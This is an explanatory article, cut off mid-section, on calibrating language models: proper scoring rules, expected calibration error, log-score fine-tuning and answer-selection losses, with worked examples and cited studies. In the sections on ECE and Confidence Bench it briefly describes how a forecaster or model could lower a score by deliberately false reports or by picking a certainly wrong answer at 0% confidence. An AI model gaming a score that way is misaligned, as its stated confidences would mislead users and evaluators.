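# Fine-tuning language models on the log score and calibrating them by answer selection

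## Calibration, proper scoring rules and the probability of an answer

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. People increasingly want to use those probabilities as forecasts, such as the chance that a diagnosis is right or that a team wins its next match. Developers can make the probabilities more trustworthy by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They can score the model by its log score, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer that turned out right. They can also use answer selection, which trains the model to favour the right answer in a list of possible ones. Both methods draw on a theory of forecasting that began in the 1950s with the problem of grading weather forecasts.

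### From tokens to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Most answers take several tokens. The probability of a whole answer $a = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$ to a question $x$ is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it:

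$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

*Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks* (Estienne, Vera and colleagues, 2026) uses this product to turn a text generator into a classifier. In one of its examples, the model has to name the category of an encyclopedia article, and the right label is "Educational Institution". If the model gives "Educational" a probability of 0.6 and then gives "Institution" 0.9, the label's probability is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the loss on the answer, −ln 0.54 = 0.616, is the sum of the losses on its two tokens (0.511 + 0.105).

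The product is the probability of one exact string, but the same answer can be written in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and each has its own probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define the probability of an answer as the sum of the probabilities of all strings with that meaning. Nobody can list all those strings, so they estimate the sum by sampling many responses, having a second model reduce each one to a short canonical answer, and counting how often each answer appears. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this difficulty because the whole response is a single letter.

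### Calibration and expected calibration error

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. If $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $\hat{P}$ its confidence and $Y$ the truth, perfect calibration means

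$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

This condition covers only the answer the model ranks highest. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call it confidence calibration in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, and also list two stricter versions. Classwise calibration applies the same test to the probability of each possible answer separately, and distribution calibration applies it to the whole list of probabilities at once. If a model always forecasts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three outcomes whose real frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, it passes the confidence test, but its probabilities for the second and third outcomes are badly wrong.

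Expected calibration error (ECE) is the standard summary. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $n$ predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states one of three confidences each time.

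| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 32 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 12 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.07. If all 100 answers are put in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.66, the accuracy is 0.65, and the ECE drops to 0.01, although no prediction has changed. The ECE drops because the overconfidence at the top cancels the underconfidence at the bottom.

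Very fine bins instead make the ECE too high, because each bin holds few cases and chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, describe both errors and point out that researchers almost always fit the bins on the data they are testing. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, use ten equal bins and warn that the choice affects the result.

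### Proper scores

A scoring rule grades a single forecast against the single outcome that followed. Write $p$ for the forecast, $q$ for the true probabilities and $S(p, y)$ for the penalty when $y$ happens. The forecaster's expected penalty is $S(p, q) = \sum_k q_k S(p, k)$. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it, the rule is proper if

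$$S(q, q) \le S(p, q) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q,$$

and strictly proper if equality holds only when $p = q$. Under a proper rule, in the words of *Proper local scoring rules* (2011), "honesty is the best policy". Some authors count rewards instead of penalties, which flips the signs and nothing else.

A simple scoring rule can reward overconfidence. Suppose the penalty is 1 minus the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the true probability of rain is 0.7 and the forecaster reports $r$, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r. This falls as $r$ rises, so the forecaster minimizes it by reporting 100% instead of 70%.

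The log score and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules. The log score is $\log p_y$, the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, and it depends on nothing else in the forecast. Its negative, $-\log p_y$, is the log loss, and the average log loss over a dataset is the cross-entropy loss that language models already train on. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared error $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of the event and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. With more than two outcomes, the Brier score sums the squared errors over all of them.

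The proof that the log score is strictly proper takes a few lines. Add and subtract $\sum_k q_k \log q_k$ in the expected loss:

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_k q_k \log q_k}_{H(q)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}}_{\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}$$

The term $H(q)$ is the entropy of the truth, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. The forecast does not appear in it, so the forecaster cannot change it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from truth to forecast. To see that it is never negative, use the fact that $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Summing over the outcomes that can occur,

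$$-\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k} \;\le\; \sum_k q_k \left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right) = \sum_k p_k - 1 \;\le\; 0.$$

Equality throughout requires $p_k = q_k$ for every $k$. The expected loss therefore has exactly one minimum, at the truth.

Here are the numbers for an event with a true probability of 0.7, using natural logarithms.

| Report | Expected log loss | Entropy + KL | Expected Brier score |
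|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.611 + 0.082 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.611 + 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.611 + 0.154 | 0.25 |

The honest report has the lowest expected Brier score and the lowest expected log loss. Reports of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier score, but the overconfident report of 0.9 exceeds the minimum expected log loss by nearly twice as much as the report of 0.5. A report of 1.0 would have an expected Brier score of 0.30 and an infinite expected log loss.

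In training, nobody knows $q$ for a real question, and each question usually comes with a single observed answer. Waghmare and Ziegel show that one answer per question is enough in principle, because the average of a strictly proper score over many different questions is best only when each forecast matches that question's true conditional probabilities. This result describes the ideal minimum, and a network trained on finite data may not end up calibrated.

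### Calibrated and useless

Calibration is easy to achieve with uninformative forecasts. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days and says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody learns anything about tomorrow. Bröcker (2008) makes this point about weather forecasting in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*. *CALIBER* (2026) gives the example of a language model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

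*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows how much two perfectly calibrated forecasts can differ in score. In its example, the event has a 90% chance in half of all cases and a 10% chance in the other half. A constant forecast of 0.5 and an informed forecast of 0.9 or 0.1, matching each case, are both perfectly calibrated, so with unlimited data both have an ECE of zero. However, the constant forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25, against 0.09 for the informed one, and an expected log loss of 0.693, against 0.325.

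The identity from the proof explains how a proper score picks up the difference. Collect all the cases where the forecast was some particular $s$, and let $c$ be the true frequencies among those cases. Within that group the expected log loss is $H(c) + \text{KL}(c \,\|\, s)$. Averaging over groups gives

$$\text{expected log loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\text{KL}(c \,\|\, s)]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[H(c)]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

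The calibration part is zero exactly when the stated probabilities match the frequencies. The refinement part is small when the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes. Bröcker derived such a split for every strictly proper score with finitely many outcomes. The names of the parts vary. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, traces calibration loss back to "validity" and "reliability", and refinement loss to "sharpness" and "resolution".

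We can illustrate the split by comparing the model from the binning example with one that gives the same 100 answers but always states a probability of 0.65, its overall accuracy.

| | Three confidences | Always 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.07 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.206 | 0.228 |
| of which calibration | 0.007 | 0 |
| of which refinement | 0.199 | 0.228 |
| Log loss | 0.610 | 0.647 |
| of which calibration | 0.025 | 0 |
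| of which refinement | 0.585 | 0.647 |

The constant forecaster has the lower ECE, but the other forecaster does better on both proper scores. The other forecaster's miscalibration is also easy to repair. Relabelling 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.3 as 0.4 removes it completely, whereas no relabelling can recover the information that is lost in a constant forecast. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove the general result that adjusting the predicted scores afterwards can reduce only the calibration part.

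The same conflict appears in a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the original probabilities had the best Brier score, but the proposed calibration methods had the best ECE. Estienne and colleagues explain that the new methods improved calibration but lost discrimination, and they would choose the system with the better Brier score.

Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration metrics should have no role in judging a finished system, only in diagnosing one under development. That seems right for the purpose of ranking systems, but it is less convincing when a user sees "90%" on a screen and takes it at face value. The user cannot tell from a Brier score of 0.206 that answers marked 90% are correct only 80% of the time in this case.

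### Why ECE is not a proper score

ECE is not a scoring rule, because it cannot grade a single forecast. Honest forecasting also does not minimise it on a finite sample. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the events' true probabilities are scattered between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster reports a different number each time, so when ECE groups identical reports, every group contains one event. The observed frequency in each group is then 0 or 1, which differs from the forecast by at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Even a forecaster who always reports a number slightly above 0.5 gets a lower ECE than the honest one.

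Wider bins reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) compares an honest forecaster whose $n$ reports spread over $m$ bins with a constant forecaster whose reports all fall in one bin. The sampling error is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$ for the honest forecaster and $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the constant one. With ten bins, the honest forecaster's sampling error is roughly three times as large.

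A forecaster can also lower its ECE by deliberately making false reports. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes a run of fair coin tosses, followed by events that are certain to fail and then events that are certain to happen. Suppose there are 100 of each, and the coin lands heads 54 times. The honest reports of 1/2, 0 and 1 give an ECE of 0.013. After the tosses, a strategic forecaster reports 1/2 for eight of the events that are certain to fail. The 1/2 bin then holds 54 successes in 108 cases, and the ECE is exactly zero. Under the log loss, each of those eight false reports adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the total loss, whereas an honest report would have added nothing.

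A deeper mismatch is that ECE uses the absolute gap between truth and forecast, so it cannot be the calibration part of any proper score. Every strictly proper score has its own measure of distance between the two, such as the KL divergence for the log score. Ferrer and Ramos note that for any such distance, the best single forecast for a varying probability is its mean. The average absolute gap is smallest at the median instead. If the true chance is 0.2 in two thirds of cases and 0.8 in the rest, the mean is 0.4, but a constant forecast of 0.2 has a smaller average absolute gap (0.20 against 0.27).

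Hartline and colleagues constructed a calibration measure that forecasters minimise by reporting honestly. It splits the predictions in two at a random threshold, squares the total error on each side, and averages over thresholds. Honest reporting minimises the measure when all the forecasts are made before any outcome is known. When outcomes arrive one by one, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* proves that no measure can be exactly truthful and also tell calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones.

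### The event and the model's own answer

A percentage next to an answer can be the probability of an event or the probability that the model's answer is correct. The second probability exists only once the model has picked an answer. For instance, a model may give a home win probability 0.5, a draw 0.3 and an away win 0.2. If it picks the home win and its probabilities are good, that answer is also correct with probability 0.5. The two numbers can easily differ for a yes-or-no question. If an event has probability 0.2, the model answers "no", and that answer is correct with probability 0.8.

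*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a benchmark of football forecasts, collected models' probabilities for home win, draw and away win, along with their overall confidence in each forecast. The probabilities broadly matched observed frequencies, with deviations in several ranges. The outcome forecast as most likely came true in 49.8% of matches in the least confident group and 73.1% in the most confident group. The confidence ratings were therefore useful for ranking forecasts, but the benchmark does not treat them as calibrated probabilities of being right.

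*Confidence Bench* scores only the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 four-option questions, had them state this probability with each answer, and scored it with the Brier score. Someone who guesses at random and reports 25% scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both since superseded, scored 0.103, and five models scored worse than the random guesser.

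A perfectly calibrated model can still score worse than the guesser. If it is right half the time and always states 50%, it scores 0.25. Only a score clearly above 0.25, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367, proves miscalibration. Scoring only the confidence in the chosen answer also leaves a loophole, because the rule is proper for that confidence but doesn't reward choosing the correct answer. A model could choose an option that is certainly wrong, state 0%, and get a perfect score. Scoring the probabilities of all the options closes this loophole.

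*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes confidence in one answer from uncertainty about the question. A model may give its top answer a probability of 0.5 and either put the other 0.5 on a single alternative or spread it evenly over fifty. Its confidence in the top answer is the same in both cases, but the entropy is 0.69 nats in the first and 2.65 nats in the second.

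A language model assigns a probability to the words of an answer, and it can also write a probability such as "70%" in its text. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats the two as separate measurements and does not assume they are equal. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects more strongly to reading output probabilities as confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right and its only rival has 40%. A model that always gives the better answer is right 60% of the time, while one that gives each answer in proportion to its chance of being right is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Training for accuracy therefore pushes the output probability of the better answer towards 1, whatever its real chance of being right.

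The objection applies to models trained mainly to give correct answers, but much less to a model fine-tuned on the log score of observed answers, because that model's expected loss is lowest when its output probabilities are the forecast, for example 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other.

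## Fine-tuning on the log score of observed answers

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of text by minimizing the log loss. Fine-tuning for calibration uses the same loss on different text. Each training example pairs a question about an outcome, such as who won a match or how a person answered a survey, with the answer that turned out to be right.

### One training step

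A training example consists of a prompt and a completion. The prompt contains the question and any information available before the outcome. The completion is the outcome in a fixed form, such as "yes" or "no", plus a marker that ends the text. If the completion has tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

This is the negative of the full log score. The model reads the prompt $x$, but the sum skips the prompt's tokens, which is called masking. *Centaur* (2024) fine-tuned a language model on people's choices in psychology experiments and masked everything except the human responses, so that training would not teach the model to complete the experimenters' instructions.

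Masking seems to help only a little. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with masking on a large collection of survey answers, personal preferences and random draws, then repeated the training with the loss on every token. The average divergence between the models' answer distributions and the true ones rose from 0.069 to 0.075.

To see what one step does, write the loss at a single position in terms of the logits:

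$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to the logit $z_k$ of any token $k$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

The gradient is the predicted probability minus a one-hot label, which is 1 for the observed token and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. If the outcome was "yes", for example, the label is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

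| Token | Probability | Label | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| no | 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| all other tokens, summed | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the logit of "yes" rises and every other logit falls in proportion to its token's probability. This includes the logits of "no", "Yes" with a capital letter, "Probably" and anything else the model might have written. The model therefore learns the format of the answer along with the forecast, whereas a loss normalised over the listed answers does not lower the logits of other tokens.

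Fine-tuning can make a model much more likely to answer in a valid format. Sorensen and colleagues measured the answer mass, the total probability on valid answers, on seven datasets held out of training. It was about 50% for the pretrained models and more than 90% after fine-tuning.

Averaging the loss over tokens can distort the probabilities a model learns when answers differ in length. Suppose two answers are equally common, one has two tokens and the other has four, and they start with different tokens. If the developer divides each example's loss by its length, the short answer gets weight 1/2 and the long one 1/4, so the loss is lowest when the model gives the short answer's first token a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/2. Summing the token losses of each answer avoids this, as does using single-token answers that all have the same end marker.

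### How yes-or-no outcomes teach a probability of 0.7

Each outcome either happened or did not, so no single label contains the number 0.7. The number comes from the balance between examples. Take ten prompts that look the same to the model, seven of which ended in "yes", and suppose the model puts all its probability on "yes" and "no". If it gives "yes" a probability of $p$, the gradients on the "yes" logit add up to

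$$7(p - 1) + 3p = 10p - 7$$

This is zero at $p = 0.7$. At $p = 0.5$, each of the seven "yes" outcomes pushes the logit up by 0.5 and each of the three "no" outcomes pushes it down by 0.5, so the logit rises. At $p = 0.7$, the total upward push is 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 and the total downward push is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, so they cancel.

Real prompts are rarely identical, but they share the model's parameters. Let $s(x)$ be the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit for prompt $x$. After one small training step on $x$ with outcome $y$ (1 or 0) and learning rate $\eta$, the forecast for another prompt $x'$ moves by approximately

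$$\Delta s(x') \approx \eta\,\bigl(y - p(x)\bigr)\,\nabla s(x) \cdot \nabla s(x')$$

The dot product is large when the two forecasts depend on the parameters in similar ways. Training on an upset in one football match will therefore shift the forecasts for similar matches but change a forecast about rainfall little. Which matches count as similar depends on the distinctions the model can draw. If home teams win 90% of one kind of match and 50% of another, both kinds are equally common, and the model cannot tell them apart, its forecast will settle near 70% for both. That forecast is calibrated, but a better model would forecast about 90% for one kind and 50% for the other.

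A large model can also draw too many distinctions. If it can recognise every training prompt, it can reach zero loss by memorising each outcome and giving it a probability of 1. Memorising takes repetition, which is one reason to train for only one epoch (a single pass through the data). In that pass, the model predicts each answer before training on it. Sorensen and colleagues trained for one epoch for this reason, and *Centaur* also used one.

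### The optimum is a distribution over strings

The log score is strictly proper, so the expected loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the training answers for each prompt. That distribution is over exact strings, so two wordings of the same answer count separately. Suppose the question "What is the capital of France?" appears many times in the training data, and 60% of the answers read "Paris" while 40% read "It's Paris". At the optimum, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, although there is no doubt about the capital. The average loss on this question also cannot fall below 0.673 nats, the entropy of the 60/40 split.

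The probability of a string is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{string}) = P(\text{meaning}) \times P(\text{wording} \mid \text{meaning})$$

Only the first factor is a forecast, but the second can change which answer looks most likely. Suppose a conference will take place in Paris with probability 0.55 and in Lyon with probability 0.45. If the training answers use two wordings for Paris equally often and only one for Lyon, the optimal model assigns 0.275 to each Paris string and 0.45 to "Lyon", so "Lyon" is the most probable string even though the conference is more likely to be in Paris.

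Adding the probabilities of the two Paris strings recovers 0.55, in line with Nakkiran and colleagues' definition. Writing every outcome in one form is easier and prevents the problem. The wording factor is then 1, so the probability of the string is the forecast.

The training answers also determine which probabilities the model learns. If they are correct answers, the optimal model gives each answer the probability that it is correct. If they are answers people gave, and 30% of people made a particular mistake, the optimal model gives that mistake a probability of 0.3.

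### Hard and soft targets

A single observed answer is a hard target. If the developer knows the whole distribution $q$ over answers, they can train the model on it directly as a soft target. The cross-entropy loss becomes $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$ and its gradient becomes $p_k - q_k$. A hard target drawn at random from $q$ gives the same gradient on average, so the two methods have the same optimum, but hard targets add noise. When the model already gives "yes" the correct probability of 0.7, a soft target produces no gradient, but a hard target still pushes the "yes" logit up by 0.3 in 70% of cases and down by 0.7 in the rest.

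In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) compared the two on a task where they knew the distribution exactly. They asked models for one random number from a named distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and spread, and told them to output only the number.

Soft targets need an extra construction here, because a number takes several tokens and the loss works one token at a time. The researchers first listed the possible outputs, rounding continuous distributions to a finite grid, and gave each output its probability. They then arranged the outputs in a trie, a tree in which answers with the same opening tokens share a branch. The target for the next token $v$ after a prefix $s$ is the share of the remaining probability that continues with $v$:

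$$q(v \mid s) = \frac{\text{total probability of answers that begin with } s, v}{\text{total probability of answers that begin with } s}$$

For example, suppose the answers are 1, 12 and 2, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model writes one digit per token.

| Written so far | Targets for the next token |
|---|---|
| nothing | "1": 0.8, "2": 0.2 |
| 1 | end of answer: 0.625, "2": 0.375 |
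| 12 | end of answer: 1 |
| 2 | end of answer: 1 |

Multiplying the target probabilities along a branch gives the original probability of the answer. For the answer 12, this is 0.8 × 0.375 × 1 = 0.3. The soft loss at each prefix is the KL divergence from these targets to the model's next-token probabilities.

At each training step, the program draws one answer from the target distribution and averages this loss over the answer's prefixes. Since the entropy of the targets is fixed, the KL loss and the soft cross-entropy have the same gradient. The hard-target version draws an answer the same way but trains on it with the ordinary loss from the start of this section.

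Baldelli and colleagues tested both versions on 12 models from four families, with between 0.6 billion and 27 billion parameters. They trained only small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, and left the original weights unchanged. They used 24 families of distributions for training and kept 12 others for testing. They trained the soft version for 189 optimiser steps. A hard target carries less information, so they drew 16 new answers per prompt in each epoch and trained the hard version for 1,988 steps. Drawing new answers also meant the model had no fixed label to memorise.

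To judge the results, they drew 1,000 numbers per prompt and computed the Wasserstein distance to the target, which is the average distance the samples would have to move to match it. They divided this by the width of the target's middle 90%, so that narrow and wide distributions count equally. The error fell for nearly every model, by a median factor of two to four. On the 12 unseen families, the error of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, fell from 0.246 to 0.097 with soft targets and to 0.116 with hard ones. The improvement also held across four wordings of the prompt. Each fine-tuned model's highest KL divergence from the target was lower than the original model's lowest.

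The unequal number of steps makes the main comparison hard to interpret, so the researchers retrained four models on soft targets for 2,016 steps. On the sampling task, the soft-target and hard-target versions were then statistically indistinguishable. This is good news for forecasters, because real events provide only hard targets. The soft version had already reached the same KL divergence with about a tenth of the steps, but the researchers never trained the hard version for fewer than 1,988 steps, so it may not have needed that many either.

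The training made the models worse at arithmetic. The table shows estimated scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, averaged over the 12 models. The flexible score counts a response as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it.

| GSM8K score | Before | Soft targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.494 | 0.321 | 0.414 |
| Flexible | 0.645 | 0.529 | 0.551 |

Results varied widely around these averages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B went from solving 62% of problems to 2% with soft targets and 3% with hard ones, while Qwen3-14B improved slightly. Scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense mostly held steady or rose. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without any reasoning makes models write less, which lowers their scores on problems that need several steps. More training does not always make the drop larger. Qwen3-1.7B fell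 from 69% to 48% after the short run with soft targets but was back at 69% after the long one.

Baldelli and colleagues use "calibration" to mean agreement between a model's output probabilities and a target distribution, which they distinguish from a model's uncertainty about its own knowledge. A model could draw perfect samples from a Gaussian and still be badly overconfident in its answers to history questions. Their experiment shows that cross-entropy training can make output probabilities accurate when the prompt states the distribution, but it does not test whether a model can work out the right probability for a question about the world.

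### Survey answers and human choices

Surveys supply soft targets for questions about people, because thousands of respondents answer the same question. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners or college graduates, divide their answers among the options. They minimized the KL divergence from the survey's distribution to the model's.

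On OpinionQA, a set of about 500 questions absent from the training data, the fine-tuned models' Wasserstein distance to the real answers was 32–46% lower than with the best prompting method. For Llama-3-70B it fell from 0.138 to 0.094. A uniform guess over the options scores 0.178. The best possible result, from a fresh sample of real respondents, is 0.031, about a third of the fine-tuned model's distance.

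Suh and colleagues also compared three ways to present the same survey data: the full distribution of answers, each answer repeated in proportion to its frequency, and only the most common answer as the label. The full distribution worked best and the most common answer worst. The latter result follows from the loss. If 60% of a group chose A and 40% chose B, the label is always A, so the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 1. A single-answer label teaches the right probabilities only if it is drawn at random from the distribution. Datasets that settle disagreements by majority vote discard that distribution.

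Training on answers repeated in proportion to their share of the distribution should have the same optimum as training on the full distribution, apart from rounding. Suh and colleagues found that repeating answers did worse by more than rounding could explain, so the gap must have arisen during training. Baldelli and colleagues saw no such gap on their own task when both methods trained for the same number of steps.

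Sorensen and colleagues trained on individual answers. Each training sequence describes a task and then gives several answers from one person or one random process, and the loss covers all the answers. They measured ECE for three models on five multiple-choice datasets from sources outside the training data, and the fine-tuned version had the lowest ECE in 9 of the 15 cases. On answers to the World Values Survey, the fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B had an ECE of 0.006, compared with 0.015 for the pretrained model and 0.223 for Google's instruction-tuned version. On another dataset of opinions, however, fine-tuning raised the model's ECE from 0.069 to 0.116. Pretrained models are a strong baseline because they were also trained on the log score, and most of the gap is between them and the instruction-tuned models.

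Work on psychology experiments uses the same loss to predict what a participant will do next. *Centaur* fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by training adapters equal to 0.15% of its parameters. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), Centaur predicted new participants' behaviour better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) extends the method to predict a person's actions in one task from their behaviour in another. It computes the loss only on the action tokens, not on feedback or outcome text, and also evaluates its predictions by log loss (negative log-likelihood). A lower log loss means the forecasts improved, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement is calibration.

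### Training on real outcomes

Most real events happen once, so the developer has one hard target per question. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards and trained a model to name the idea that had performed better. The loss is the negative log probability of a single label, 0 or 1. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B went from 20.1% accuracy to 77.1%, ahead of GPT-5's 61.1%. Guessing at random would get about 50%, so part of the gain probably comes from the model learning to answer in the required form. Accuracy also cannot show calibration. A model that is right 77% of the time might give its answers an average probability of 0.77 or 0.99. (The related *Future-as-Label* (2026) also applies a log score to resolved events, but uses it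 as a reward in reinforcement learning for probabilities that the model writes out.)

Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, measured calibration on models that predicted whether a given user would like or dislike a comment from the Luxembourgish news site RTL.lu. The prompt showed between 3 and 72 of the user's earlier reactions, and the model answered 1 for a like or 0 for a dislike. They fine-tuned two open models from the Ministral 3 family for one epoch on 57,185 cases and tested them on 13,759 cases from other users.

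| Forecaster | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's past share of likes | 0.590 | 0.0642 | 0.2476 |
| Ministral 3 3B, original | 0.491 | 0.1650 | 0.2813 |
| Ministral 3 8B, original | 0.536 | 0.2004 | 0.2937 |
| Ministral 3 3B, fine-tuned | 0.709 | 0.0087 | 0.1880 |
| Ministral 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.758 | 0.0056 | 0.1618 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.687 | – | – |

Google's Gemini has no calibration scores because its interface does not reveal the token probabilities.

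The original 8B model was overconfident almost everywhere. It gave its answers an average probability of 0.75 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong, both far above its accuracy of 0.54. After fine-tuning, these averages were 0.78 and 0.66, and the overall average was 0.753, compared with its accuracy of 0.758.

An ECE of 0.0056 is about as low as this test can measure. With two possible answers, the model's confidence is always at least 0.5, so only five of the ten bins can contain cases. If the cases were spread evenly over those five, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.006 by chance.

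The low ECE is still less impressive than the Brier score. Likes make up 61% of the reactions, so always predicting a 0.61 chance of a like would also give an ECE near zero. The Brier score of that constant forecast would be 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.238, which is better than the baseline that uses each user's past reactions. The fine-tuned 8B model's Brier score of 0.1618 is about a third lower than the constant forecast's, so the model distinguishes comments a user will like from those the user will dislike.

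The original models also had some of this ability. Given one comment that a user liked and one that a user disliked, the original 3B model gave the liked comment the higher probability of a like 61% of the time, yet its accuracy was below 50%. A simple correction of its probabilities would have partly fixed the low accuracy. Fine-tuning raised the 61% to 76%, which no correction that preserves the order of the forecasts can do.

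Two design choices make the study a less direct test of the procedure in this section. The loss covered the whole sequence, including the instructions and the users' comments, so the models trained on ordinary text as well as on outcomes. For the evaluation, Schwager and colleagues computed probabilities over the full vocabulary and then divided those of 0 and 1 by their sum, so the calibration scores don't reflect how much probability the model put on other tokens.

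## Calibrating by training the model to select the right answer from a list

In answer selection, the training loss compares the listed answers with each other, whereas Schwager and colleagues normalised over them only at evaluation. For models that generate text, the method dates back to *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021). Jiang and colleagues found that the best question-answering models of the time were badly overconfident, and tried to correct this with two losses that use the list of possible answers.

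### Two losses over the candidate set

A multiple-choice question comes with a candidate set $I(X)$, the list of options for question $X$. Jiang and colleagues put the question and its lettered options in the prompt, and the model writes out the text of an answer instead of its letter. They compute the probability $P(Y \mid X)$ of each option as a string and take the most probable option as the model's answer. The confidence in an option is its share of the answer mass:

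$$P_N(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(Y \mid X)}{\sum_{Y' \in I(X)} P(Y' \mid X)}$$

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.30, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, and gives the remaining 0.50 to text not on the list. Dividing each option's probability by the answer mass, 0.50, gives normalised probabilities of 0.60, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04.

Both losses use the score $s(Y) = \log P(Y \mid X)$. The softmax loss for the right answer $Y$ is

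$$L_{\text{softmax}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(Y)}}{\sum_{Y' \in I(X)} e^{s(Y')}}$$

Since $e^{s(Y)}$ is $P(Y \mid X)$, the fraction equals $P_N(Y \mid X)$, and the loss is the negative of the candidate-normalised log score. If the first option in the example is right, the softmax loss is −ln 0.60 = 0.511. The full log loss would be −ln 0.30 = 1.204, because it also penalises the probability assigned to unlisted text.

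The margin loss compares the right answer with each wrong answer separately:

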